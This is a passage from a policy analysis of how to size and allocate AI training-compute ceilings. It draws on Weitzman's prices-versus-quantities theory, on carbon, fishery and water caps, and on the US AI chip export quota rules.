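How to weigh these arguments depends on how harm changes as training runs get larger. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked when a regulator should fix the amount of an activity and when it should charge a price and let firms choose the amount. The two methods give the same result if the regulator has perfect knowledge, but they differ when it has to commit before it knows the firms' costs.

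Weitzman measured the activity as something desirable, such as clean air. The equivalent here is restraint, meaning the compute that developers forgo. Its benefit is the harm avoided, and its cost is the value of the lost training. His main result, slightly rearranged, is:

Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) ÷ (2 × C″²)

Δ is the expected advantage of a price over a fixed quantity, and σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about the cost of a little more restraint. C″ is how fast that cost rises as restraint increases. B″ is how fast the extra benefit changes, and it is negative because each further unit of restraint prevents less harm. Weitzman's rule is that a fixed quantity does better when benefits curve more sharply than costs. If σ² and C″ are both 1, a B″ of −0.5 gives a Δ of 0.25, which favours the price, while a B″ of −4 gives a Δ of −1.5, which favours the fixed quantity.

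Suppose each additional operation adds about the same small amount of harm. A fee equal to that harm would then work well, because developers with valuable projects would pay it and others would train less. If the regulator underestimated demand for compute, developers would use more than expected, but the extra value would roughly match the extra harm. A ceiling would still be useful against extreme cases, and it could sit well above typical need.

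If harm jumps at some scale of training compute, a fee set too low could let a run exceed that scale. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that requires a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply the aircraft is inefficient, but offering to pay for them might bring too few. For a dangerous jump in AI capability, the ceiling should likewise be a hard limit set below the jump. It can still be well above typical need. If typical need is 10^25 FLOP and the jump comes at 10^28, a ceiling of 100 times typical need is still a tenth of the compute at which the jump occurs.

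Nobody knows where such a jump would be. Suppose it is certain to lie between 10^25 and 10^29 FLOP and is equally likely to fall in each of the four tenfold bands. Raising the ceiling from 10^25 to 10^26 then allows runs with a 25% chance of crossing the jump, and raising it to 10^27 makes that 50%. Even though the jump itself is sudden, the risk the regulator faces rises gradually with the ceiling, so there is no obvious place to stop. The choice depends on the size of the loss compared with the value of larger models. Someone who fears extinction will put the ceiling at the bottom of the range or below it, while someone who expects serious but recoverable damage may accept a much higher one.

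Weitzman's analysis gives the cautious side some further support. When regulators don't know how sharply costs and benefits curve, he thinks fixed quantities are better at avoiding very bad mistakes. He also shows that quantities work better relative to prices if the cost and benefit of restraint tend to rise together. That could easily happen with AI, because a better training method makes each operation more valuable to developers and possibly more dangerous. Under a fixed fee, they would then buy more compute just when restraint mattered most. Prices work relatively better when many independent firms have different costs, but frontier companies are few and use similar methods.

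Existing proposals for compute taxes have aims other than reducing danger. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses a tax on purchases of data-centre compute as a response to AI's demand for resources such as electricity and water. *Position* (2026), which favours taxing the tokens that models produce, objects that a tax per operation falls when software becomes more efficient, even if AI displaces as much economic value as before. A tax per operation meant to reduce danger would have the same fault, and so does a FLOP ceiling.

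The tax would also have to be very high to restrain a frontier company. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. A 20% tax would add $28 million, which would hardly change the plans of a company like OpenAI, projected to spend $9 billion on research compute in 2025.

A regulator can combine a price with a limit. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes "Plan A", a scenario by Larsen and colleagues in which countries cap the total production of compute and sell permits to the highest bidder. An authority could tell from the permit price how badly developers wanted more. For single runs, the authority could allow up to 2 × 10^25 FLOP without charge, charge a steep fee for runs between that and 10^26 FLOP, and forbid anything larger. This would suit a regulator who expects harm to rise gradually with compute but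 can't rule out a jump.

### A high run limit with little hardware

One way to get a long breakout time without blocking unusual projects is to set a generous limit per run and a tight one on chips. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals that forbid training above 10^27 FLOP and also limit processing speed, to 10^20 FLOP/s in Aguirre's case and 10^19 FLOP/s in one led by Andrea Miotti. Aguirre's speed limit concerns running AI systems, but a training cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s at 40% utilisation would reach 10^27 FLOP in about nine and a half months. At the same utilisation, a cluster of 10^19 FLOP/s would need eight years.

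No developer would start an eight-year run while methods were improving threefold a year. If the longest practical run is a year, the slower cluster can reach only 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which becomes the real ceiling. The authority doesn't have to settle every dispute about which operations count, because the chips already limit the total.

This design suits an authority that worries most about sudden breakout and can count chips reliably. MIRI's team thinks intelligence services could probably find sites with around 10,000 H100-equivalents, while clusters below 100 might be quite difficult to find. The design also works best for developers with few customers, since a tight hardware limit would also restrict their ability to serve customers.

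The hardware limit needs some margin of its own, because training speed depends on how the chips are used. At 40% utilisation and the usual 16-bit precision, 16 H100s would take five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's team gives two years for the same chips because it assumes 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which H100s process about twice as fast. A developer could therefore train 2.5 times as fast without adding chips.

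### A low default with quick exceptions

An authority could instead keep the ceiling near typical need and let developers apply to exceed it. Under MIRI's draft, a technical body could permit training above the prohibition line for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and would oversee those runs. The head of that body could also change the thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council, where the United States and China each have a veto, approved it. Because this fast procedure is reserved for security risks, it would not help a developer with a harmless project and a deadline.

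Slow decisions would defeat the purpose. At fivefold growth a year, typical need rises by about half in 90 days, the length of one review under S. 5616. If a developer applied for 1.5 times the ceiling, that amount would be typical by the time it got an answer.

The number of applications matters as well. If licence holders plan 200 runs a year and needs vary as in the table, a ratio of 3 produces about 34 applications at first, and a ratio of 10 about five. After a year with the ceiling unchanged, a ratio of 3 would produce about 134. Staff would then have to let a long queue build up or approve applications with little scrutiny.

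A low default ceiling makes sense if runs slightly larger than today's may be dangerous, most legitimate runs need similar amounts of compute, and the authority has enough experts to review requests for exceptions quickly. But it favours large companies, which can afford staff to write applications. If the authority approves nearly every request, the real ceiling will be well above the official one.

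### Higher ceilings for a good safety record

A tiered licence would raise a developer's ceiling as its record of compliance grows. The ratio of the ceiling to typical need might start at 2, rise to 5 after inspectors have examined two of the developer's models and found its records accurate, and reach 10 after several years without a serious breach. This would give developers a reason to report honestly, and the authority would get to know each one before allowing it to do anything unusual.

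Allowing a higher ratio for developers with good records works if past conduct is a good guide to conduct at a larger scale. A developer that keeps accurate records and secure facilities will probably continue to do so. Skill in controlling models may not carry over, because a bigger model can behave in ways its developer has never dealt with. OpenAI had as much experience as almost anyone, yet it needed nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done in July 2026. The highest ratios would also go to the developers nearest the frontier, where the case for a low ratio is strongest. An authority could avoid that by giving developers with good records faster decisions or a larger annual allowance, while keeping the same limit per run for everybody.

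Newcomers start without a record. Unless they can build one with small models at modest cost, tiers will preserve the lead of existing companies.

### A shared reserve

Developers rarely all need extra compute in the same year, so the authority can keep individual allowances near typical need and keep a shared reserve for failed runs and unusually large projects.

Suppose 20 licence holders have yearly needs that vary independently, with the same spread of half an order of magnitude. To limit each holder's chance of running short to 2%, the authority would have to give everyone ten times typical need, or 200 units in total. If they all drew on one pool, about 80 units would give the group a similar chance of having enough. The authority could then license far less spare capacity, which would leave less hardware available for a breakout.

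The saving depends on developers' needs being independent. If a new method made larger runs attractive to everyone, all 20 developers would apply in the same month and the reserve would run out. Developers are also likely to ask for more than they need, because any share they leave unused goes to a competitor. To discourage this, the authority could require evidence of a failed run or charge for withdrawals.

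A developer should not be able to use the reserve for one very large training run. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, which extends Weitzman's analysis to permits, finds that fixed quantities can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. Ten runs of 10^25 FLOP use the same amount of compute as one run of 10^26, but they are poor substitutes if danger depends on the size of the largest model. The reserve can make annual allowances more flexible without raising the limit per run.

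## Checking the choice against other capped resources

No country yet caps training compute, so arguments about the right margin rely heavily on calculation. But governments have long limited carbon emissions, fish catches and the water people take from rivers. Some of those limits were far above ordinary use, and others were above what scientists thought safe.

### Europe's first carbon allowances

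The EU Emissions Trading System limits carbon dioxide from power stations and heavy industry. Governments issue a fixed number of allowances, each permitting one tonne of emissions, and companies may trade them. In the first phase, from 2005 to 2007, each government drew up a national cap and gave away almost all its allowances.

Nobody had reliable emissions data for the plants in the scheme, so governments asked companies for recent figures. *Over-Allocation or Abatement?* (Ellerman and Buchner, 2006) describes a largely voluntary process with little time for checks. Companies knew that their allowances would depend on what they reported, so they had a reason to choose higher figures when in doubt. But officials compared the reports with other information, and firms had an interest in challenging their competitors' inflated claims. The European Commission also cut 290 million allowances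 from the national plans.

The ceiling still ended up above actual use. In 2005, plants received 2,088 million allowances and emitted 2,007 million tonnes, a headroom ratio of 1.04. The ratio rises to about 1.09 if we include the allowances governments were holding back for new plants and auctions. When governments began publishing emissions figures in late April 2006, the price of an allowance fell from €29.20 to €13.35 in four days. It reached zero in 2007 because, as the European Commission explains, companies could not carry surplus first-phase allowances into the second phase.

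A surplus doesn't prove that a cap had no effect, because some companies may have cut emissions to sell allowances. To check for such cuts, Ellerman and Buchner estimated what emissions would have been without the scheme. They treated the companies' reported baseline of 2,078 million tonnes as a figure for 2002 and adjusted it, country by country, for economic growth and the usual fall in emissions per unit of output. That gave 2,150 million tonnes for 2005, about 144 million more than plants emitted.

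If the true baseline was 6.4% lower than companies reported, almost all of that reduction disappears. Ellerman and Buchner thought such a large systematic error was unlikely, and put the real reduction at between 50 and 200 million tonnes. But they suspected that baselines in eastern Europe were somewhat inflated. The apparent cut there was 12%, against 5% in the west, even though eastern firms had less experience of markets and several of their governments had not yet set up the registries needed for trading.

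Anderson and Di Maria (2011), in *Abatement and allocation in the pilot phase of the EU ETS*, estimated the missing baseline with a statistical model of historical industrial emissions. They found about 280 million surplus allowances and 247 million tonnes of reductions over the three years. They also found 73 million tonnes of emissions that would not have occurred without the scheme, possibly because companies were unsure about future policy. A company has a reason to keep its emissions high if it expects its next allocation to depend on them.

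In an earlier version of the study, Di Maria, Anderson and Convery estimated reductions of 107 million tonnes and extra emissions of 119 million, meaning that the scheme slightly increased emissions overall. Neither version's total deserves much confidence, because the two differ on whether the scheme raised or lowered emissions.

An AI authority that sets ceilings as a multiple of reported need would create the same incentive to over-report. With a headroom ratio of 3, every extra operation in the baseline adds three to the ceiling. Developers also have more room to exaggerate than power companies did. The hypothetical developer used 40 × 10^24 FLOP over the year, but only 8 × 10^24 of that was in the run counted under SB 53, so a vague request for "training compute" could produce answers that differ by a factor of five. The authority would do better to collect records that developers made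 before they knew a ceiling would depend on them.

Ellerman and Buchner's test for over-allocation would also be useful. It compares the surplus of a whole group with the surpluses of its individual members:

net ratio = group's net surplus ÷ sum of its members' surpluses

Some German plants had a total of 46.2 million allowances left over, while others were 25.3 million short. The net surplus was 20.9 million, and its ratio to the total left over was 0.45, which is consistent with ordinary differences between plants. In Lithuania, only three plants were short and the ratio was almost 1. A compute authority could do the same calculation with annual allowances. A ratio near 1 would mean that almost every licence holder had compute to spare, and a few cancelled projects would not easily explain that.

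The second phase of the European scheme also produced a surplus, despite better data. The Commission could now use verified emissions, and the cap was about 6.5% lower than in 2005. Then the 2008 economic crisis reduced emissions further than planned for, and a large surplus held down the price until the phase ended in 2012. A regulator can use an accurate baseline to correct for exaggeration, but still cannot know from it what companies will need three years later.

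### A slack cap on American power plants

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) has limited carbon dioxide from power plants in a group of northeastern US states since 2009. It began with far more headroom than the European scheme. UPI's *U.S. multi-state group to lower emissions* (2013) reports that plants in the nine member states emitted about 91 million tons in 2012 under a cap of 165 million, so the headroom ratio was 1.8.

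The US Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2014) put emissions since 2009 at roughly 35% below the cumulative cap and attributed the gap mainly to cheap natural gas. This suggests the states forecast the energy market badly, regardless of what companies had reported about their past emissions.

The cap may have reduced emissions despite this room. *Why have greenhouse emissions in RGGI states declined?* uses econometric models to separate the programme's effect from those of the recession, gas prices and other environmental policies. It estimates that emissions would have been 24% higher without the programme, and that the programme accounts for about half of the region's reductions.

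The result is surprising for a cap so far above use. One possible reason is that the states set a minimum price for allowances, so power companies still paid for each ton even when allowances were plentiful. The price fell from about $4 a ton to that minimum, according to the working-paper version of the study (Murray, Maniloff and Murray, 2014). But a few dollars a ton seems a weak incentive for so large a change, and the programme's estimated impact may include effects that the models could not isolate, such as the region buying more electricity from elsewhere.

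A steep enough fee on compute could work in the same way under a generous ceiling.

In 2014, the states lowered the cap to 91 million tons, about the level of emissions in 2012. According to RGGI's market report for 2014, the cap would then fall by 2.5% a year, with further reductions to account for the unused allowances from 2009 to 2013. Emissions kept falling faster than the cap, and the Acadia Center (2016), an environmental advocacy group, reports that they were 6.3% below it in 2015.

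RGGI also created a reserve for years when the lower cap proved too tight. From 2015 it held 10 million allowances a year, about a tenth of the cap, and released them only if the market price passed a set level. The Maryland Department of the Environment (2016) gives the level as $6 in 2015, rising to $10 by 2017. A price trigger spares officials from judging individual requests, which would be one of the harder jobs in running a shared compute reserve. But the trigger needs an active market, which a scheme with a handful of frontier companies might not have.

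### Catch limits above scientific advice

The EU sets an annual limit, called the total allowable catch, for each commercial fish stock. Scientists, chiefly at the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, estimate how much fishers can take without depleting the stock, and ministers then negotiate the limit. Catch limits therefore most closely resemble compute caps that start from an estimate of how much training compute would be dangerous.

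Between 2001 and 2019, EU ministers set an average of six in ten fishing limits above scientific advice, according to *Uncovering the EU member states most responsible for setting fishing quotas above scientific advice*, although the average excess shrank from 39% to 10%. However, Saving Seafood (2019) reported an estimate by the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, that the excess had grown from 9% in 2018 to 16% in 2019.

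Ministers are only partly to blame for limits that exceed the scientific advice. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Analysis of Fisheries Council agreement on fishing opportunities in the north-east Atlantic* (2019) found that 32% of the limits the Commission proposed for 2019 already exceeded the advice before negotiations, and 41% did afterwards. The two percentages cover different numbers of stocks, so the difference is only a rough measure of what bargaining added.

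The limits for 2020 are more worrying for anyone who hopes regulators will be cautious when the science is uncertain. Ministers set 51 limits above the scientific advice, and for 35 of those the scientists had used a special precautionary method because they lacked good data (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2020). For 15 stocks, some of which may be among the 35, scientists advised catching nothing or not targeting the fish, and ministers exceeded that advice in every case.

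Advice about dangerous levels of training compute would be at least as uncertain. A company could truthfully tell ministers that a lower ceiling would cost it money this year, while scientists could offer only a wide range of estimates for the danger. A licensing authority that expects political bargaining to add 10 or 16% to its ceiling can allow for that in advance, and the excess would be small compared with a tenfold safety buffer. The authority can't make the same allowance for a decision to permit an activity when the advice was zero, because that excess can't be expressed as a percentage.

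Political pressure doesn't always push limits above the advice. ClientEarth (2023), an environmental law group, found that the share of limits above the advice fell from 48% in 2020 to 25% in 2023. The European Commission (2025) says that ministers set 81% of the Atlantic and Skagerrak-Kattegat fishing opportunities for 2026 at sustainable levels, though it helped to broker the agreement it was assessing.

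These counts measure decisions about limits and don't isolate the limits' effect on fish stocks. ClientEarth attributes continued overfishing partly to shortcomings in the scientific advice, so a limit that followed the advice exactly could still have been too high. Fishers also leave some quotas uncaught because they either don't want more fish or can't find them. A limit that nobody reaches may therefore be generous, or the stock may be in poor condition.

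A compute authority could misread unused allowances in much the same way. Developers who use half of their allowance may need less compute than expected, or may have moved work into activities the rules don't count.

### Unused water licences

England introduced its present system of water licences in the 1960s. Most licence holders received the right to take a fixed volume from a river or aquifer, regardless of how much water was available. Defra, the environment ministry, says that much of this water goes unused, yet the regulator can't offer it to anyone else. Changing a licence that damages the environment is slow and expensive.

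The Environment Agency's figures for individual river catchments show how far licensed volumes exceed actual use. In *Cherwell, Thame and Wye*, licences allow 46 million litres a day and recent use averages 22 million, a headroom ratio of 2.1. *Aire and Calder* gives 461 million litres licensed and 295 million used, and *Broadland Rivers* gives 237 million and 154 million. Both ratios are close to 1.5. These ratios are based on several years of recorded use, unlike the early European carbon baselines.

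Some of the spare room in water licences is needed, because a farm or water company needs more in a dry year than in an average one. The agency therefore cannot simply reduce every licence to average use. Defra planned to base replacement permits on each holder's peak use over at least ten years, including dry ones, and to remove the remaining "paper water" where it posed a risk. Holders would be able to appeal. A compute authority could similarly look at a developer's highest yearly use over several years, including years with failed runs. The method suits water better, because ten-year-old records are almost no guide to a frontier company's present needs.

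Removing unused volume from water licences has taken decades. From 2028, the Environment Act 2021 will let the Environment Agency reduce some underused licences without compensation, but only if the holder has taken at least 25% less than the licensed volume in each of the previous 12 years. A holder can protect its full volume by using more than 75% of it in just one of those years. A similar rule in an AI licence would encourage developers to run needless training every few years.

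In Australia's Murray-Darling basin, people began to use water rights that had long been idle, a problem that an Australian parliamentary committee describes in *Water buybacks and water trading*. New South Wales calls a licence a "sleeper" if its holder uses none of the year's allocation and a "dozer" if the holder uses very little. The state stopped issuing new licences after 1986 because it feared that people would take too much water, but it left the unused ones in place. Livestock farmers kept many of these for droughts.

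Owners later activated the licences when they sold property or changed what they farmed. Trading gave the rest a market value. In a pilot scheme for trade between states, sellers had not been using 99% of the 9.5 billion litres they sold. A 2004 assessment found that sleepers and dozers accounted for half of sales in northern Victoria. These figures do not show how much of the water would have stayed in the river without trading, since some owners might have begun irrigating anyway.

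Without an effective cap on total water use, unused ("sleeper") licences that become active take water from the environment. Under an effective cap, total use stays the same, but everyone else's allocation becomes less reliable. Diversions in the Murray-Darling Basin have been capped since 1995, and the Murray-Darling Basin Authority told the committee that activating sleeper licences should not increase the total. The committee was not fully convinced, and recommended an audit because nobody knew how many sleeper licences remained.

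An AI scheme could easily accumulate sleepers. Suppose 20 licence holders each have an annual allowance of 10^26 FLOP and use a tenth of it. Together they use 2 × 10^26 FLOP a year, and the authority may come to think of that as the scheme's normal size. If one company could buy the others' unused allowances, it could lawfully use about 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP. A ban on trading would not be enough, because the company could buy the licence holders instead. The authority could prevent this by reviewing allowances whenever a licence changes hands. A per-run limit would stop the buyer from putting all the compute into one model.

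### Permanent rights and temporary ones

The carbon schemes cleared their surpluses within a few years, while governments are still dealing with unused water rights decades later. RGGI's surplus was as large as those on many English rivers, so size explains little of the difference, and the legal form of the right seems to matter more.

| Scheme | Headroom ratio | What holders had | How governments removed the surplus |
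|---|---|---|---|
| EU carbon market, 2005 | 1.04 to 1.09 | Allowances valid for one three-year phase | The allowances expired |
| RGGI, 2012 | 1.8 | Allowances that remained usable later | States cut the cap and reduced later caps to absorb the surplus |
| Three English catchments | 1.5 to 2.1 | Licences for a fixed volume | The regulator changes or revokes licences, subject to legal safeguards |
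| Murray-Darling basin | No comparable figure | Tradable entitlements | Some states reduced allocations; the national government bought entitlements |

The Australian committee thought that letting owners trade sleepers had contributed significantly to over-allocation, but it opposed cancelling them, to protect secure property rights in water. Buying rights back is expensive. The national programme to buy water for the environment had a budget of $3.1 billion, although that also covered active entitlements. Some states had been harsher on sleepers. An irrigators' representative told the committee that, under one water-sharing plan in New South Wales, sleeper licences with no history of use lost 89% of their water, while licences with a full history lost about 60%.

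Even limits that expire can meet resistance. *The European Union's Emissions Trading System in perspective* reports that nine member states sued over the Commission's cuts to the caps they had proposed for the second phase. All nine were expected to keep taking part during the cases, which might take three or four years. Despite these disputes, companies had no permanent right to the previous caps.

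For AI, an allowance that lapses each year is safer. If unused compute could accumulate, a developer with a yearly allowance of 10^25 FLOP could save it for three years and then use 3 × 10^25 FLOP on one run, unless a separate limit prevented it. But expiry may lead developers to use up compute at the end of the year that they would otherwise have saved.

### What a loose start can buy

The best argument for initial slack comes from the first phase of the European carbon market. The EU created this phase as a trial to prepare for the Kyoto Protocol's binding targets, which began in 2008. The launch was rushed: only five governments submitted their allocation plans on time, and on the opening day only Denmark had a working national registry, the system that records who holds allowances. Poland's registry didn't start until a year and a half later.

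A tight cap would have forced companies to buy allowances before many potential sellers could deliver them. Even under the loose cap, shortages at western power companies pushed prices above €20 while eastern firms with spare allowances were largely absent from the market. By the end of the trial, the EU had working registries, outside verification of companies' reports and three years of emissions data, which it used to set a lower cap.

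The rules for verifying emissions could also be useful for compute. Companies calculated their emissions from records such as fuel consumption, and independent auditors checked the results. Larger plants had to use more accurate and expensive methods. An AI authority could likewise accept simple estimates from a university team but require detailed chip logs from a company near its ceiling.

RGGI's history also suggests that a slack cap can make a later cut more acceptable. The states cut their cap by 45% when power plants' emissions were already about that far below it, so the new limit required little immediate change. But neither case proves that the slow start was necessary, because nobody ran a similar scheme with a tight cap from the beginning. The slack also made allowances cheap, which weakened the incentive to cut emissions. *Assessing the impact of the EU ETS using firm level data*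 (Abrell, Ndoye Faye and Zachmann, 2011) studied more than 2,000 firms and found that the move to the second phase affected how much they cut their emissions.

An AI authority might get most of the same experience by requiring developers to report their compute for a year or two before any ceiling applied. That would avoid granting generous allowances that developers later came to regard as theirs. But reporting alone would not show how developers behave near a limit or which counting rules they try to exploit.

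### Where the comparison breaks down

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever plant emits it, so a carbon regulator cares mainly about the total. Lithuania had about twice as many allowances as it needed in 2005, but its surplus was only 0.3% of the EU's allowances and hardly mattered for the climate. But if a single frontier company had twice the compute it needed, strict ceilings for the other licence holders would not offset the risk of one oversized run.

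Fisheries are a somewhat closer comparison, because a cautious limit on cod doesn't help an overfished stock of sole. But fish stocks usually decline over several seasons, and managers can lower the next year's limit when a survey finds fewer fish. By contrast, a single training run might produce a dangerous model before anyone could respond.

Carbon regulators can also correct mistakes afterwards. RGGI could deduct its old surplus from later caps because a ton emitted in 2012 does about as much harm as a ton emitted in 2016. But lowering AI compute ceilings later would not undo the release of a dangerous model. A generous trial period therefore makes more sense for developers whose largest permitted run would still be well below the frontier than for companies already at the frontier.

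Frontier developers would also use up the slack in a compute ceiling faster than power plants did under RGGI. RGGI's cap stayed slack for the five years it took to correct it, because emissions fell. With frontier training needs growing fivefold a year, a headroom ratio of 1.8 would last little more than four months. Allowances are more likely to sit idle for long periods among developers of small models, or if companies move to methods that need less training compute, as OpenAI did for a while with GPT-5. Such a move would resemble the arrival of cheap gas in RGGI's power plants.

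Unused compute rights also become more powerful over time. A million litres of water will irrigate about the same area of crops in three years as it does now. But if training methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer that leaves an allowance unused for three years can then use it to achieve what would originally have taken 27 times as much compute.

An AI authority would have one advantage over the early carbon regulators, who had to collect baselines for more than 10,000 plants in a few months. Only a few companies train frontier models, so inspectors could examine each company's records in detail before setting its ceiling.

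## Dividing the total among developers and countries

An authority that limits a whole group's yearly compute must also decide how much each licence holder may use. It can base allowances on past use, judge applications, give every holder the same amount, or auction allowances. The method can matter more to a small developer than the size of the total.

### One incumbent and one entrant

Suppose the authority allows two developers a combined 10^27 FLOP a year and divides this into 100 blocks of 10^25. The incumbent used 90 blocks last year and now wants 120. The entrant used 10 and wants 40, including 12 for the final training run of its main model.

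If the authority divides the total by past use, the incumbent gets 90 blocks and the entrant gets 10. The incumbent can carry on, but the entrant can't finish its planned run even if it cancels every experiment. Companies also have a reason to exaggerate their past use, as they had in the first European carbon scheme.

Dividing the total according to what developers apply for helps those that plan to grow. The incumbent asks for 120 blocks and the entrant for 40, so the authority could cut both requests to 62.5% and grant 75 and 25. But if the incumbent asked for 200, it would get 83 and the entrant 17. Inspectors can question a request, but a company with hundreds of researchers can always describe more experiments to justify it.

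Equal shares give each company 50 blocks, more than the entrant can use but little more than half of what the incumbent used last year. The incumbent could also split itself into two companies and collect two of the three shares, so the authority would have to treat companies with the same owner as one.

An auction favours developers that expect to earn a lot from compute and can raise the money. At $2 per H100-hour, a block costs about $14 million in chip time. Suppose that, after this cost, the incumbent values its first 80 blocks at $10 million or more each and any others at $4 million each, while the entrant values its first 10 at $10 million or more each and any others at $6 million each. If the authority charges everyone the highest losing bid, the price is $6 million per block. The incumbent buys 80 blocks and the entrant buys 20. The entrant can now complete its run, but it must raise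 $120 million for the allowance on top of $280 million for the chips.

The authority could also give the blocks away and let the companies trade. With these values, the starting point determines who pays, but trading leads to the same split of 80 and 20 either way because each block goes to the company that values it more.

| Method | Incumbent's blocks | Entrant's blocks | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
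| Past use | 90 | 10 | None |
| Applications, cut in proportion | 75 | 25 | None |
| Applications, if the incumbent asks for 200 | 83 | 17 | None |
| Equal shares | 50 | 50, of which 10 go unused | None |
| Auction | 80 | 20 | Incumbent pays the authority $480 million, entrant pays it $120 million |
| Past use, then trading at $6 million a block | 80 | 20 | Entrant pays incumbent $60 million |
| Equal shares, then trading at $6 million a block | 80 | 20 | Incumbent pays entrant $180 million |

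The result for past use with trading assumes that the incumbent will sell allowances. But the incumbent might earn more by keeping a competitor's model off the market than by accepting $60 million, and with so few frontier companies, the entrant may have nobody else to buy from. Under equal shares with trading, people could set up companies just to collect allowances and sell them.

An authority that wants new competitors could reserve enough blocks for each serious entrant to complete one run, then auction the rest. In the example, reserving 20 blocks would give the entrant the same number it gets in the auction, without the $120 million charge. The authority would still need a per-run limit, whichever method it chose.

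### Quotas in the AI Diffusion Framework

The closest existing practice is US chip export licensing. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which foreign buyers may receive advanced chips. In January 2025 it issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have set numerical limits for most of the world. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the rule's text.

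The bureau measures chips in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers it runs twice as fast, but each number is half as long, so the TPP stays the same. An order's TPP is the sum of its chips' TPPs. A quota in TPP is therefore a hardware cap, and it covers fewer chips as chips get faster.

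The US AI Diffusion Framework left the United States and 18 close allies largely unrestricted and kept the near-ban on chip sales to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Each country in between had a quota of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) for 2025 to 2027. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, puts that at roughly 50,000 high-end chips. Chips that arrived before 2025 didn't count toward the quota. A government that gave the United States security assurances could have its quota raised by up to 100%.

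The bureau chose equal shares for countries. India and Malta had the same quota, or one chip for about every 29,000 Indians and one for every 11 Maltese.

Within a country, the bureau would normally approve applications in the order they arrived until the licensed total reached the quota, then refuse the rest. Applicants had to submit a purchase order, and the bureau would generally license no more chips than the order listed. A purchase order is better proof of need than a forecast, but it could be conditional on getting the licence, so a company could claim chips before committing any money. At about $31,000 a chip, the price implied by the MIRI draft's estimate, a single buyer with $1.6 billion could have used up a country's whole quota, leaving nothing for an entrant still raising funds.

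Small buyers had some protection because each customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and these chips didn't count towards the country's quota. The bureau applied the limit to the ultimate parent company, so a buyer couldn't increase its allowance by creating subsidiaries.

Large buyers could apply for a national authorisation, which let a company build up a stock of chips in one country on a fixed schedule, from 633 million TPP (40,000 H100s) in early 2025 to 5,064 million (320,000) in 2027. The stock could therefore grow about 2.8-fold a year, much slower than the fivefold annual growth in frontier training runs.

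Companies based in the United States or the 18 allies could instead apply for a universal authorisation, which covered many countries at once. They could place up to 25% of their computing power outside the allied group, and up to 7% in any one country there. US companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A company with 2 million H100s could put 140,000 in one middle-group country, while one with 100,000 could put only 7,000 there. The formula favoured incumbents because a company's foreign allowance grew with the number of chips it already owned.

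The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that company allowances were separate from country quotas. A country with three nationally authorised companies could eventually have had 960,000 H100s on top of its quota of 50,000. The quota limited buyers without an authorisation but did not cap the country's total.

### Reasons for the sizes, and the withdrawal

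The bureau wanted the three-year schedule to give industry some predictability while limiting the spread of the most advanced models and the largest clusters. It declined to set quotas for later years because security needs and the industry were changing. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that the United States should not "offshore" the technology and that the world's AI should run on American systems. *Computational Resource Control*, an analysis from the Indian defence institute IDSA, says the small-order exemption covered deployments too small to pose a significant risk to US security.

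These reasons support having limits and letting small orders through, but they don't explain why 50,000 chips was a better figure than 20,000 or 200,000, and they aren't based on any measure of what buyers in each country needed. Equal quotas for very different countries suggest that the bureau was thinking mainly about how large a cluster it would tolerate.

The framework never operated. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded most of the framework only on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's summary. The framework is therefore evidence of how a government designed quotas, but not of how companies would have behaved under them.

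### The draft of March 2026 and the rule that followed

In late February 2026 the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft replacement. It would have required US approval for chip exports to anywhere in the world, with conditions that depended on the size of the order. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* and CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* describe the main steps:

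- Up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, the exporter would get accelerated approval.
- Medium-sized buyers would need authorisation before applying, and would have to disclose how they used the chips and admit US inspectors. For orders of up to 100,000 chips, the buyer's government would also have to give assurances.
- At 200,000 chips or more, the buyer's country would have to negotiate with the US government over security guarantees and investment in American data centres.

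These figures were thresholds that a buyer could exceed by accepting more conditions. The investment condition would also have worked like a price. In earlier deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, buyers reportedly had to invest a dollar in the United States for each dollar they spent at home, which roughly doubles the cost. Rich governments can pay that, so this kind of negotiation favours much the same buyers as an auction, though diplomatic influence also helps.

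The department withdrew the draft on 13 March. A US official called the draft preliminary, and a former official thought the withdrawal reflected disagreement within the administration.

A narrower rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, concerns companies based in China and other embargoed countries that rent American chips in foreign data centres. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give such companies access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the bureau adds up the capacity of linked data centres that share work. That makes sense if the concern is a single large training run, because unconnected sites could not easily run one together.

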